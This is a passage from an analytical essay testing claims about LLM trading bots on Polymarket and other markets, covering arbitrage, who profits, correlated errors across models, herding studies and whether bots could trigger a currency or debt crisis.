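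A less obvious version uses related contracts. If "yes" on "more than 100 millimetres" costs 41 cents and "no" on "more than 120 millimetres" costs 55, the pair again costs 96 cents. It pays a dollar in a dry or very wet month, and two dollars if the total falls between the two limits. An LLM can read thousands of contract titles and find pairs in which one outcome implies the other. Ordinary code can then watch the prices.

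*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, an August 2025 paper that Chepkova cites, estimates that arbitrage traders together made about $40 million on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. The exchange charged almost no fees then. Under the 2026 fees, trading on a 2-cent gap in the rain contract would lose money, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a newcomer could earn now.

Speed trading relies on prices that lag behind other markets. Polymarket has contracts on whether bitcoin will be higher at the end of a 15-minute period than at the start. Suppose bitcoin jumps to 0.1% above its starting price two minutes before the end, and its moves over two minutes have a standard deviation of 0.1%. It then has about an 84% chance of finishing above the starting price. If someone is still offering "yes" at 60 cents, the first bot to buy it gains 24 cents on average, before fees. The calculation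 takes one line of code and a live feed from a crypto exchange.

One account that reportedly worked this way, 0x8dxd, turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month, according to Chepkova. Bitquery's list also includes an account of that name, with 4.8 million trades and $1.8 million in fees.

A bot that waits for an LLM will usually be too slow to take an offer before it disappears. The open-source system TradingAgents takes over 240 seconds per decision, so the bitcoin contract would settle before it decided. The models in *Prediction Arena* acted on prices from the start of each cycle, and those prices could be out of date by the time the models finished reading and reasoning.

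Even a delay of a minute or two can cost money. For *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2027) built a program that copied the trades of successful Polymarket wallets in October 2026, spending about $1 of real money on each purchase. The copies were confirmed a median of 112 seconds after the original trades. In 13 of 20 purchases the copy cost more than the original, and the median difference across all 20 was one cent. The researchers do not attribute the whole difference to the delay, but the rain trade with a 3-cent gap had less than one cent left after costs.

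Slow bots have a better chance in markets that take days or weeks to settle, where a good reading of the news can still be useful the next day. To make money in those markets, though, an LLM's forecasts have to be more accurate than the market price, and most are not.

### Who makes the profits

Most Polymarket traders lose money. Jia and Sun looked at 1.54 million wallets in 2026, up to 17 October, and found that 68.66% had lost money, while the top 1% took 89.2% of all gains. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in 588 million trades. The top 1% of profitable wallets, a smaller group than the top 1% of all wallets, took 76.5% of the profits.

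This concentration of profit may not reflect skill, since the wallets that bet the most would collect most of the gains even if everyone were guessing. The money traded is nearly as concentrated as the profit. The top 1% of wallets account for 79.2% of it, according to Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*. Brown (2026), in *Polymarket Losers Are Discovering an Age-Old Truth*, adds that profits are similarly concentrated in other betting businesses. In 2015, for example, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits.

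Silverman and colleagues found that bots as a group had made $131 million since the start of 2025, while everyone else had lost the same amount. If 5% of two million wallets were bots, the average profit was about $1,300 per bot. But most of the bots lost money. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts, fewer than 1% of the bots, which made more than $100,000 each.

A later sample looks worse for frequent traders. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts from 7 May to 19 June. The typical account lost less than $2. Among the 11% that made at least 1,000 trades, all of which would count as bots under Della Vedova's definition, the typical loss was about $140. A third of these frequent traders lost more than $1,000, and 27% gained that much.

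Bitquery examined markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August. The wallets it identified as machine-run together lost $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after them, or about $840 each. Of these wallets, 34.4% made money, compared with 37.8% of other wallets.

Fees explain part of the contrast with Bloomberg's $131 million, because Polymarket did not charge them widely for most of the period Bloomberg studied. They don't explain all of it, since the bots Bitquery studied had a small net loss even before fees. Bitquery's sample is also small, at nine days of short-lived markets, and the two analyses define bots differently. Both found that most bots lose money.

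All these studies count wallets, and one person can own several. As Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out, trade records also leave out some transfers of contracts into and out of a wallet, so profit figures for individual wallets are estimates.

#### Why a list of top earners misleads

A top-20 list favours whoever takes the biggest risks. Suppose 95,000 people and 5,000 bots trade without any skill. The people break even on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The bots trade far more and lose $2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If each group's results follow a bell curve, the luckiest person ends up about $430 ahead, while the 20th-best bot is about $24,500 ahead. Bots fill the entire top 20, even though 58% of all the bots have lost money.

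In the August data, machines were only about 4% of the wallets but roughly one in seven of those that made over $10,000 and one in six of those that lost over $1,000. The crypto news site ChainCatcher raised the same objection to the claim about 14 of the top 20. That claim could be accurate and still give no reason to expect a profit from running a bot.

#### Prices matter more than predictions

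Della Vedova told Bloomberg that the winning bots enter markets earlier and at better prices, while ordinary traders pick the right outcome more often and still lose money. The bots therefore don't seem to be better forecasters. Traders can be right more often and still lose because a contract's price already reflects its chance of winning. A trader who pays 90 cents for contracts that win 88% of the time is usually right but loses an average of 2 cents per contract, while a bot that pays 38 cents for contracts that win 40% of the time is usually wrong but gains an average of 2 cents.

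Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of Della Vedova's paper, says that forecasting skill and trading skill were almost unrelated, and that bots behaved more like market makers. Akey and colleagues likewise found that successful traders post offers and unsuccessful ones accept them. The LLMs in *Prediction Arena* could only accept offers. In the Akey study, profits from weather contracts were spread more evenly than those from sports, which may encourage a hydrologist.

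Past success also only weakly predicts future success. Akey and colleagues found a modest tendency for good months to follow good months, but warn that this may reflect which traders stay in the sample rather than skill. Among 1,101 wallets that Jia and Sun selected for their strong records, a profitable week raised the odds of another by a factor of 2.63, but most of the effect disappeared when they excluded wallets with no gain or loss the week before.

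Their copying program gained $44 in simulated trading, but one bet on the cryptocurrency ether made $56, so the other bets lost a net $12. With real money, the program lost $3.04 of the $20.36 it spent on 20 purchases.

### What "competitive" can mean

Eythorsson writes that he is "under no illusion that my edge will last", which implies he has one. A few weeks of trading could hardly have shown it. Suppose his bot pays 40 cents, costs included, for contracts that win 43% of the time. Each contract's result has a standard deviation of about 50 cents, so the bot would need roughly 1,100 independent bets for the average profit of 3 cents to be two standard errors above zero. With an edge of 1 cent, it would need nearly 10,000.

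The forecasts also cost money. The top tournament bots spent an average of $1.40 per question. At that rate, a bot with an edge of 1 cent per contract has to buy 140 contracts to cover the cost of one forecast. At 41 cents per contract, it has to stake about $57 on every question to break even.

His platform trades on its own reading of the news, like the bots in *Prediction Arena* and unlike the market makers and speed traders that take most of the profits. He may have done better than the six LLMs on Kalshi, for example by choosing his markets well or by posting offers and waiting. It is fair to call the platform "competitive" if that means it can send orders to the same exchanges as the professionals. But there is no evidence that it is competitive on profit, and the record of similar bots makes a loss more likely than a gain.

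## Whether bots built on the same models trade alike

Even if most LLM bots lose money, they could disturb a market by making the same losing trades at the same time. Eythorsson expects this because nearly all of them run on a few models and so "think in the same way". LLMs do share many of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies. But bots differ in their data, settings and timing, and there seems to be no study of how closely the trades of independently built bots match on a live exchange.

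### The idea of model monoculture

Model monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same few AI models and so tend to make the same errors. The term is an analogy to farming, where a single disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that even in ordinary conditions, a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces.

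They use hiring as their example, and a small invented case shows the effect. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, while an algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be second or third. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

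If both firms use their own recruiters, one of them hires the good applicant 88% of the time, because the firm that chooses later often corrects the other's mistake. If both use the algorithm, their lists are identical, and the figure falls to 85%. But a firm that switches to the algorithm alone raises its own chance of hiring the good applicant from 44% to 50.5% and cuts its rival's to 40.5%. The rival then does better by switching too, and both end up at 42.5%.

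Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which a better algorithm has this effect. The loss may be small, as it is here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and concluded that, in that market, monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

People who build trading bots have the same incentive to choose the most accurate LLM. But a market, unlike the hiring example, has a way to correct shared mistakes. If many bots make the same mistake, the price moves too far, and anyone who notices can profit by trading against them.

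### What each added bot changes

Eythorsson also writes that each new agent "increases the systemic correlation". A standard formula helps to test this. Suppose N bots trade equal amounts, and each bot's trade differs from the ideal one by an error with variance s². Let r be the average correlation between two bots' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the bots' average error is

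(1 − r)s²/N + r·s².

This comes from adding N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r·s², then dividing by N². As the number of bots grows, the part divided by N shrinks because independent errors cancel, while the r·s² part stays the same.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts for a group of LLMs that made trading decisions. It reports an s² of 0.021 and a shared part of 0.010, so r is about 0.48.

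| Number of bots | Independent part | Shared part | Total | Total if r were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 0.0100 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0100 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Going from one bot to ten nearly halves the variance, but going from ten to 1,000 hardly changes it. Adding bots does not raise r, so Eythorsson's sentence is wrong if taken literally. Because r is an average over pairs of bots, it stays the same when a new bot resembles the others as much as they resemble each other.

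The bots' combined effect on the price does grow. If 1,000 bots each trade the same amount, their errors together push on the price about 22 times as hard as they would if the errors were independent. That push also grows with their share of trading, so it is five times as strong when bots do half the trading as when they do a tenth. The average correlation across the whole market also rises if bots replace traders who think differently. If the other traders' errors are independent of each other's and of the bots', the average correlation between two traders picked at random is about 0.005 when a tenth of traders are bots and 0.12 when half are. This is probably what Eythorsson means by "systemic".

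The amount of money a bot trades also matters for his claim that a bot with $10,000 adds to correlation risk "the same way" as one with $10 million. Both may make the same error, but it takes 1,000 of the small bots to move the price as much as the large one.

The table may understate the variance of the average error for bots that share a model. Ross and colleagues compared different LLMs, so the formula treats each added bot as another LLM. If 1,000 otherwise identical bots ran on only two of these LLMs, the variance of their average error would be about 0.0155, the same as for two bots.

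### Seven LLMs in 64 scenarios

To get these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 64 invented market scenarios. The scenarios differed in the recent trend, the volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its fair value. Each LLM decided how much to buy or sell. The researchers ran every scenario five times per LLM and averaged the answers.

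Buying a share for less than it is worth is sensible, so LLMs that all do so are not making a shared mistake. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each LLM responded to the gap between price and value, subtracted that response, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of LLMs. The remainder isn't always an error, since two LLMs that both follow a well-informed analyst would also count as correlated.

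The more capable two LLMs were, the more alike these remainders tended to be. This held whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Their statistical models explained 58% of the variation between pairs using MMLU-Pro and 48% using the Chatbot Arena ratings. Whether two LLMs came from the same company made no significant difference.

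If that is right, Eythorsson's problem will get worse as LLMs improve, and builders can't solve it by using GPT instead of Claude. But the sample has only seven LLMs, and the 21 pairs aren't independent, because each LLM appears in six of them. Only about three pairs were of LLMs from the same company, too few to rule out a company effect. Part of the trend could also appear if stronger LLMs simply answer more consistently, because an LLM that answers erratically won't correlate well with any other.

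### When everyone reads the same misleading news

Ross and colleagues then tested how similar behaviour affects prices. They simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. Its fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 after about a third of the rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. The traders were copies of a single LLM, mixed in varying proportions with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The LLMs received the current price and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fair value.

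With this sound information, the more LLMs there were in the market, the closer the price stayed to fair value. When all the traders were LLMs, the tracking error, or average gap between the price and fair value, was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on the gap. Similar behaviour helped here because the LLMs were all pushing the price toward fair value.

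In another test, every LLM also read eight pieces of commentary in each round. When the commentary mixed ordinary good and bad news, the LLMs still beat the noise traders, and every order they placed pushed the price towards the fair value. When all eight pieces claimed that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high, tracking error in a market made up only of LLMs rose to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the fair value, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini.

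This is good evidence that LLM traders can all be wrong together, but weaker evidence that sharing a model causes it. In every round, every trader read commentary with instructions to trade on the lower value. Ross and colleagues attribute the damage to this shared information, and note that it would affect all traders whatever their model. Three different LLMs were misled, so a mixture of the three would probably have been misled as well. The test also had no human traders, who might have believed the same eight reports.

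A common news source may be as dangerous for Eythorsson's bots as a common model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading designs, of which 12 run on models from the GPT-4 family and 14 read news.

### Mistakes that LLMs share

Larger studies outside finance also find that LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It looked only at questions that both LLMs in a pair got wrong, because two good LLMs will agree on right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 LLMs, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 LLMs and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

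More accurate LLMs agreed more often on wrong answers, as Ross and colleagues would expect. But Kim and colleagues also found that, after they adjusted for other features, two LLMs from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 7 points more often on the larger one. This result is more reliable than the null result from 21 pairs because the larger leaderboard has more than 60,000 pairs. Using LLMs from several companies therefore helps only a little.

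Taking a vote among LLMs often fails for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), LLMs that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 LLMs was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single LLM was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

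Forecasting is closer to what a trading bot does. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act almost as one.

That conclusion is too strong because of how the study measures error. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated guesses about fair coin tosses, and their guesses vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both guesses are usually too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails. The figure of 0.77 therefore includes a lot of uncertainty about the future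 that people and LLMs both face.

All three models in the same study overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Bots with that bias would tend to buy "yes" together when they should not. But the models were older and had no access to news, so the size of the bias may not apply to a current bot that searches the web.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared the models' forecasts directly, which avoids the problem with outcomes. On questions from a Metaculus tournament in spring 2025, the strongest standard LLMs gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a specially trained open model differed more. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own but the hardest to replace in a team, because its forecasts differed from the others. This supports nostreambot's reason for including Grok in its median.

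#### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated a prediction market in which ten copies of a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, each started with $100 and bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The average correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. It follows from the formula above that averaging N such copies gives the same variance as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent forecasters. For ten copies, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4.

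Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not help, as the estimated number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone at 70.2%. The average correlation between different small LLMs was lower, at 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train an LLM towards answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before this training to 0.80 after it, and it rose by a similar amount in a 70-billion-parameter version. Since nearly all commercial LLMs get some training of this kind, two bots built on the same LLM may be more alike than their builders expect.

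But the trivia questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed around popular misconceptions, so one would expect LLMs to give the same wrong answers. The copies also received no news and had no tools. The estimate of 1.4 applies to copies of one small LLM answering trivia questions, and the number for real trading bots could be quite different.

### From similar answers to similar trades

Two bots can make nearly the same forecast and still trade differently. Suppose the Calgary rain contract costs 41 cents and two bots buy only if they estimate at least a 50% chance of rain. If one estimates 49% and the other 51%, only one buys. But if a misleading article raises both estimates by 15 points, both may buy. So a large shared error will probably lead to similar trades, but a small one may not.

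In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) studied orders directly. Their simulated markets had 15 agents with different amounts of money and different goals, such as steady income or low risk. In the main experiments, five agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, five on Qwen 2.5 7B and five on Mistral 7B. The agents traded for 25 rounds, during which they received one company announcement.

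The clearest support for Eythorsson comes from markets where all 15 agents used the same LLM. When a company announced that it would issue new shares, the agents on Mistral only bought and the agents on Qwen only sold, in every run. In the mixed markets, trading after the announcement was entirely one-sided in only 4 of 30 runs. So the agents' different goals and finances did not stop them from trading alike when they shared a model. But agents on different models traded in opposite directions after the same announcement, which counts against the idea that all LLMs respond alike.

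Mixing models is not a reliable safeguard, though, because the wording of the news affects which models trade at all. When Li and Bandyopadhyay replaced a factual notice of layoffs with a version that explained and interpreted them, Mistral's agents traded at 75% of their opportunities, up from 14%. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they were still a third of the agents. The market as a whole went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

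The researchers tried the same idea on six new events, this time keeping the facts the same and adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment. On average, this shifted about a fifth of the orders from some models to others. A second set of wordings shifted about a seventh, but toward the same models in only three of the six events. A market with several models can therefore still get most of its orders from one of them, and it would be hard to predict which.

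All three LLMs were small and old by the standards of 2026. If capable models are more alike, as Ross and colleagues found, Claude and GPT might disagree less than Mistral and Qwen did. Li and Bandyopadhyay also cite Hansen and Lee (2025), who repeated a classic experiment and found that LLM agents relied more on their private information, and followed the crowd less, than human finance professionals had.

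### What makes bots differ

#### Prompts, settings and data

A builder's choice of what the LLM reads and what it is asked to do can matter a great deal. Begin and colleagues gave their ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy. *TrustTrade* (2026) found pronounced differences in how LLM agents traded, which persisted when the researchers changed how much the agents reasoned, how they were built and which sources they could use.

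*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* shows how much the list of tokens an agent sees can affect what it buys. The summer agents saw nine tokens, made up of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. These tokens made up 46.5% of their new positions, compared with 8.9% if they had picked at random. Agents chose the third-biggest gainer about 1.75 times as often as they would have if it had just missed the list. Bots on the same LLM could therefore buy different tokens if their builders wrote different lists, and a shared list could lead bots on different LLMs to crowd into the same tokens.

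Building a bot with a coding agent, as Eythorsson did, may reduce this kind of variety. People who ask the same agent for a trading bot could get similar defaults, such as the same news feeds, Kelly formula and minimum gap before a trade. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that found less variety in the code an LLM writes than in the code it learned from. Nobody seems to have tested this for trading bots, but shared defaults would make bots alike even if their forecasts came from different models.

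Some builders may also choose models other than the ones Eythorsson names. In July 2026, 86 of the 91 active agents in the summer group ran on one Chinese model, Qwen3.7-plus. The developers tested it against Claude Fable 5 on 416 past trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, but the test cost $8.25 with Qwen and $203.61 with Claude. Builders whose bots make thousands of decisions therefore have a strong reason to use the cheaper model. If most of them do, most bots will still run on the same model.

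#### Timing

In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, every LLM acts in every round. Real bots check the news at different times, and each may take seconds or minutes to decide. If 1,000 bots check once an hour at random moments, about 17 of them act in any given minute, even if they all reach the same conclusion.

When bots check the market at different times, other traders have time to respond, but the bots can also end up following each other. The first purchases raise the price, so a bot that checks ten minutes later finds a rising price as well as the original news. Bots with alerts for breaking news would act much closer together in time than bots on a fixed schedule.

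#### Randomness

Eythorsson had seen in his own field how much an LLM's answers to the same prompt can vary. In *Does AI Understand Hydrology?*, Schultze, Eythorsson and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recommend the parts of a river model for US catchments, the areas of land that drain into a river. They tested it on 14 varied catchments and 26 similar ones, using five versions of the prompt, and compared its recommendations with all 78 possible models. Gemini recommended different parts when given the same prompt again, and its recommendations depended strongly on how the prompt was structured. It often missed the best-performing models.

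The summary of these preliminary results was online by mid-March, and the team presented them at a conference in Vienna on 8 May, so the work overlapped with the trading article. The results cast some doubt on his claim that agents "reach the same conclusion at the same time". If one LLM gives inconsistent answers about a river, thousands of bots may also reach different conclusions about a budget revision.

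Trading agents show the same inconsistency. The developers of the summer agents ran 280 trading situations three times each and required the LLM to choose a trade every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of token or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The choices were no better than chance, so the models may have had no good reason to prefer one trade to another. The models might be far more consistent about dramatic news.

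Randomness helps less than it seems to, because it adds independent errors without removing shared ones. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each LLM, which removed much of the randomness in a single answer. In the extreme case where the whole independent part (0.011) is leftover randomness, using single answers would make it five times as large (0.055) and lower the correlation r from 0.48 to 0.15. But the shared part would still be 0.010, and with 1,000 bots the random part would again almost vanish.

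Begin and colleagues also found a practical limit on lowering the correlation. When they raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how random an LLM's answers are, from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%, which a builder who wants to make money has no reason to accept.

### Evidence from bots trading real money

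The closest thing to a live test is the early-2026 trial in which 3,505 real-money accounts traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens using the same Qwen model. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how similarly these agents behaved. The agents also shared a prompt template and market data, but users could change five settings, such as risk and trade size, and write their own strategies.

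On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents, or 45%, used real money to buy a token called FEET within one hour. They could not communicate to coordinate their trades, but each purchase increased the trading volume and price momentum that the others saw. Eythorsson fears this kind of behaviour.

Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. This threshold is low. With about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, an average token had around eight trades every ten minutes, so ten sales would not be unusual even if the agents acted independently. One cascade was clearly unusual, with 438 sales typically 9.5 seconds apart.

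However, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. Barton and colleagues conclude that one model can produce varied behaviour if users give it different settings, positions and strategies. This measure is also weak, because it counts a period with 400 purchases and one sale as two-sided.

The agents' portfolios became more alike over the three weeks. The average overlap between two portfolios, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47. But the organisers regularly eliminated the weakest token, and overlap would tend to rise anyway as the number of tokens fell.

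The trial cannot show how much of the herding came from the shared model. Barton and colleagues say that the model, the prompt and the market data all probably contributed, and that they did not isolate the cause. People also rush into the same cryptocurrencies, and the trial had no comparison group of human traders or of agents on other models. The Kalshi trial of six LLMs can't provide the missing comparison, because it had only one account per model.

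No published study appears to measure correlation between independently built LLM bots on Polymarket, Kalshi or any other live exchange. Xia and colleagues, who reviewed the research on trading agents in May 2026, describe correlated signals from similar models as a "mechanistically plausible" risk. A direct test would compare pairs of bots on the same model with pairs on different models, and control for the news and prices they all saw. Polymarket's public ledger could supply the trades for such a test, but it doesn't show which model each bot uses.

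## Whether similar trading could cause a crash

Hobbyists' bots look far too small to cause the debt crisis that Eythorsson describes, unless banks and funds sell alongside them. A short crash in a thinly traded share is more plausible, and in one simulation a few hundred AI agents were enough to cause one. In that simulation and in a larger model of AI wealth advice, the agents' rules for trading and selling mattered more than how many different LLMs they used.

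### From a budget revision to a funding crisis

Eythorsson imagines a country such as Turkey, Brazil or South Africa, with a deficit that looks alarming at first glance but that a careful analyst could defend. The government publishes an ambiguous budget revision, and thousands of bots downgrade the country at once. They sell, so the currency falls and the yield on government bonds (the annual return that buyers demand) rises. Other bots detect the volatility and sell too, and the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, goes up. Within minutes the market reaches crisis prices, while the central bank's officials are still reading their briefings, and the bots have already predicted that any intervention will be too small. The government then has to borrow at those prices, which makes the bots' mistaken downgrade correct.

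The shared downgrade is the most plausible step. It requires only that the bots follow Turkey and misread the news in the same way, as LLMs often do. However, Li and Bandyopadhyay's agents sometimes disagreed when they ran on different models, and a bot like Eythorsson's would ignore Turkey unless one of its exchanges listed a contract on the country.

Selling is much harder, because bots can only unwind positions in Turkish debt if they have them, and the bots on Polymarket and Kalshi own event contracts. Suppose Polymarket lists a contract on whether Turkey will default this year, and the bots' buying raises "yes" from 3 cents to 8 without any Turkish bonds being traded. Bond traders may take the new price as a warning, but they would then decide for themselves whether to sell.

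Credit default swaps are practically out of a hobbyist's reach. Banks, hedge funds and asset managers trade them under negotiated legal agreements, usually for millions of dollars at a time. Government bonds are easier to buy, but banks, pension funds, insurers and investment funds do most of the trading. No survey has been found that gives individuals' share of that trading in these three countries. A bot with a stockbroking account could sell shares in a fund that holds emerging-market bonds, but most of those shares would pass to another investor, and the fund might not have to sell any bonds.

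Currencies are the most accessible of these markets, because online brokers let individuals trade them with borrowed money. Yet *OTC foreign exchange market turnover in April 2025* (2025) shows that individuals do very little of the trading. The report is from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and surveys currency dealers every three years. The table covers spot trades, in which the two sides exchange currencies almost immediately.

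| Currency | Spot trading per day | Share driven by individuals | Share of hedge funds and proprietary trading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian real | $14.7 billion | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Turkish lira | $21.0 billion | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| South African rand | $29.5 billion | 3.0% | 15.1% |
| All currencies | $2,957 billion | 3.7% | 12.1% |

The individuals' share includes everyone who trades by hand, so bots account for only part of it. The bots' share may have grown since the April 2025 survey, which predates most of the bots that worry Eythorsson.

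If 10,000 bots with $10,000 each sold lira at once, they would sell $100 million in total. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses a common rule from market research: an order moves the price by roughly the daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading. With daily volatility of 1% and daily trading of $21 billion, the lira would fall by 1% × √(0.1/21), or 0.07%. If each bot borrowed enough to sell 20 times its own money, the lira would fall by 0.31%. A 3% fall would take about $189 billion of selling, if the rule still held for such a large amount.

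This version of the rule doesn't account for how quickly the selling happens within the day. Lira trading averages about $73 million every five minutes around the clock, so selling $100 million in five minutes could briefly cause a bigger drop.

A short drop in bond prices would hardly affect what the government pays. On ordinary fixed-rate bonds, higher yields cost it money only when it sells new ones. Suppose it sells $2 billion of bonds a week, and yields jump by 2 percentage points. If the jump lasts five minutes on a day without a sale, it costs nothing. If it lasts a week, the government pays an extra $40 million a year in interest, and if it lasts a year, about $2.1 billion a year. So the scenario requires yields to stay high for weeks or months after the bots finish selling. That could happen if banks and funds took the falling price as bad news about the country and stopped buying.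 If they thought the bots were wrong, they could buy the bonds cheaply.

A rule that cuts positions when prices become volatile is enough to cause the second wave of selling, even if traders don't share an opinion. Borrowing can have the same effect. An account with a $10,000 deposit and $200,000 in lira loses $6,000 if the lira falls 3%, and the broker may then close the position without asking. Individuals' bots can face these forced sales in currency markets, but not with ordinary event contracts, which the buyer pays for in full.

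Eythorsson's picture of central bank officials in a meeting room leaves out their trading desks. The BIS Markets Committee's *Monitoring of fast-paced electronic markets* (2018) describes how central banks follow currency markets in close to real time, and many also trade in them. But spot currency trading has no market-wide pause, as the committee's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) points out, so trading would not stop automatically to give officials time to respond.

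How long investors stay away may matter more than how fast they sell. Eythorsson contrasts his scenario with the Asian crisis of 1997 and the European debt crisis of 2010, in which human investors moved as a herd but slowly enough for governments to step in. Those crises still did enormous damage because investors stayed away for months or years. Even if his bots sold within minutes, other investors would be free to buy the next day.

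### The claim that algorithms do most currency trading

Eythorsson writes that algorithms account for an estimated 70% to 80% of spot currency trading, but this figure probably confuses electronic trading with algorithmic trading. In 2018 the BIS Markets Committee reported that over 70% of spot trading was electronic, and that algorithms submitted an estimated 70% of the orders on EBS, a major platform for trading between dealers. Neither number measures algorithms' share of all spot trading. For example, a company treasurer who buys euros by clicking on a bank's website is trading electronically but manually, although a program may well have set the price.

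The electronic share of spot trading has barely changed. Lambert (2025), in *A More Electronic FX Market?*, puts it at 71% in April 2025, down about 1.5 points from 2022, which implies a 2022 share of around 72.5%. BNP Paribas' *Algorithmic trading in Foreign Exchange* gives "almost" 75% for algorithmic spot trading and credits 2022 BIS data, so the bank has probably relabelled the electronic share. Across all types of currency trading, the electronic share is 59%, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025).

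In 2020 the BIS Markets Committee estimated that execution algorithms handled 10% to 20% of spot trading. These programs take an order someone has already decided to place and split it into smaller ones, for example $100 million into 100 trades of $1 million, which they place over time. Other programs quote prices for dealers or trade for profit. No good estimate has been found for the total share of all these programs, which could be well above 20%. But a program that splits orders doesn't assess any government's budget, so even a correct figure of 80% would be little help in estimating how many programs would sell Turkish assets on the same day.

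### August 2007 and May 2010

In August 2007, many hedge funds were using similar statistical models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive, mostly with borrowed money. At least one large fund then closed its positions quickly, probably to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings, and their losses led them to close positions too, which pushed prices further. The worst losses came from 7 to 9 August. The overall stock market showed little effect at first, because the funds were selling some shares and buying back others. Much of the loss reversed on 10 August, but funds that had already closed their positions missed the rebound.

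The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 started in a nervous market, with a program selling about $4 billion of futures on the US stock market. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume, so the program sold even faster. Many firms that normally post bids withdrew. Prices fell by about 9%. A five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return and, as Wang and Saxena note, prices recovered within the hour.

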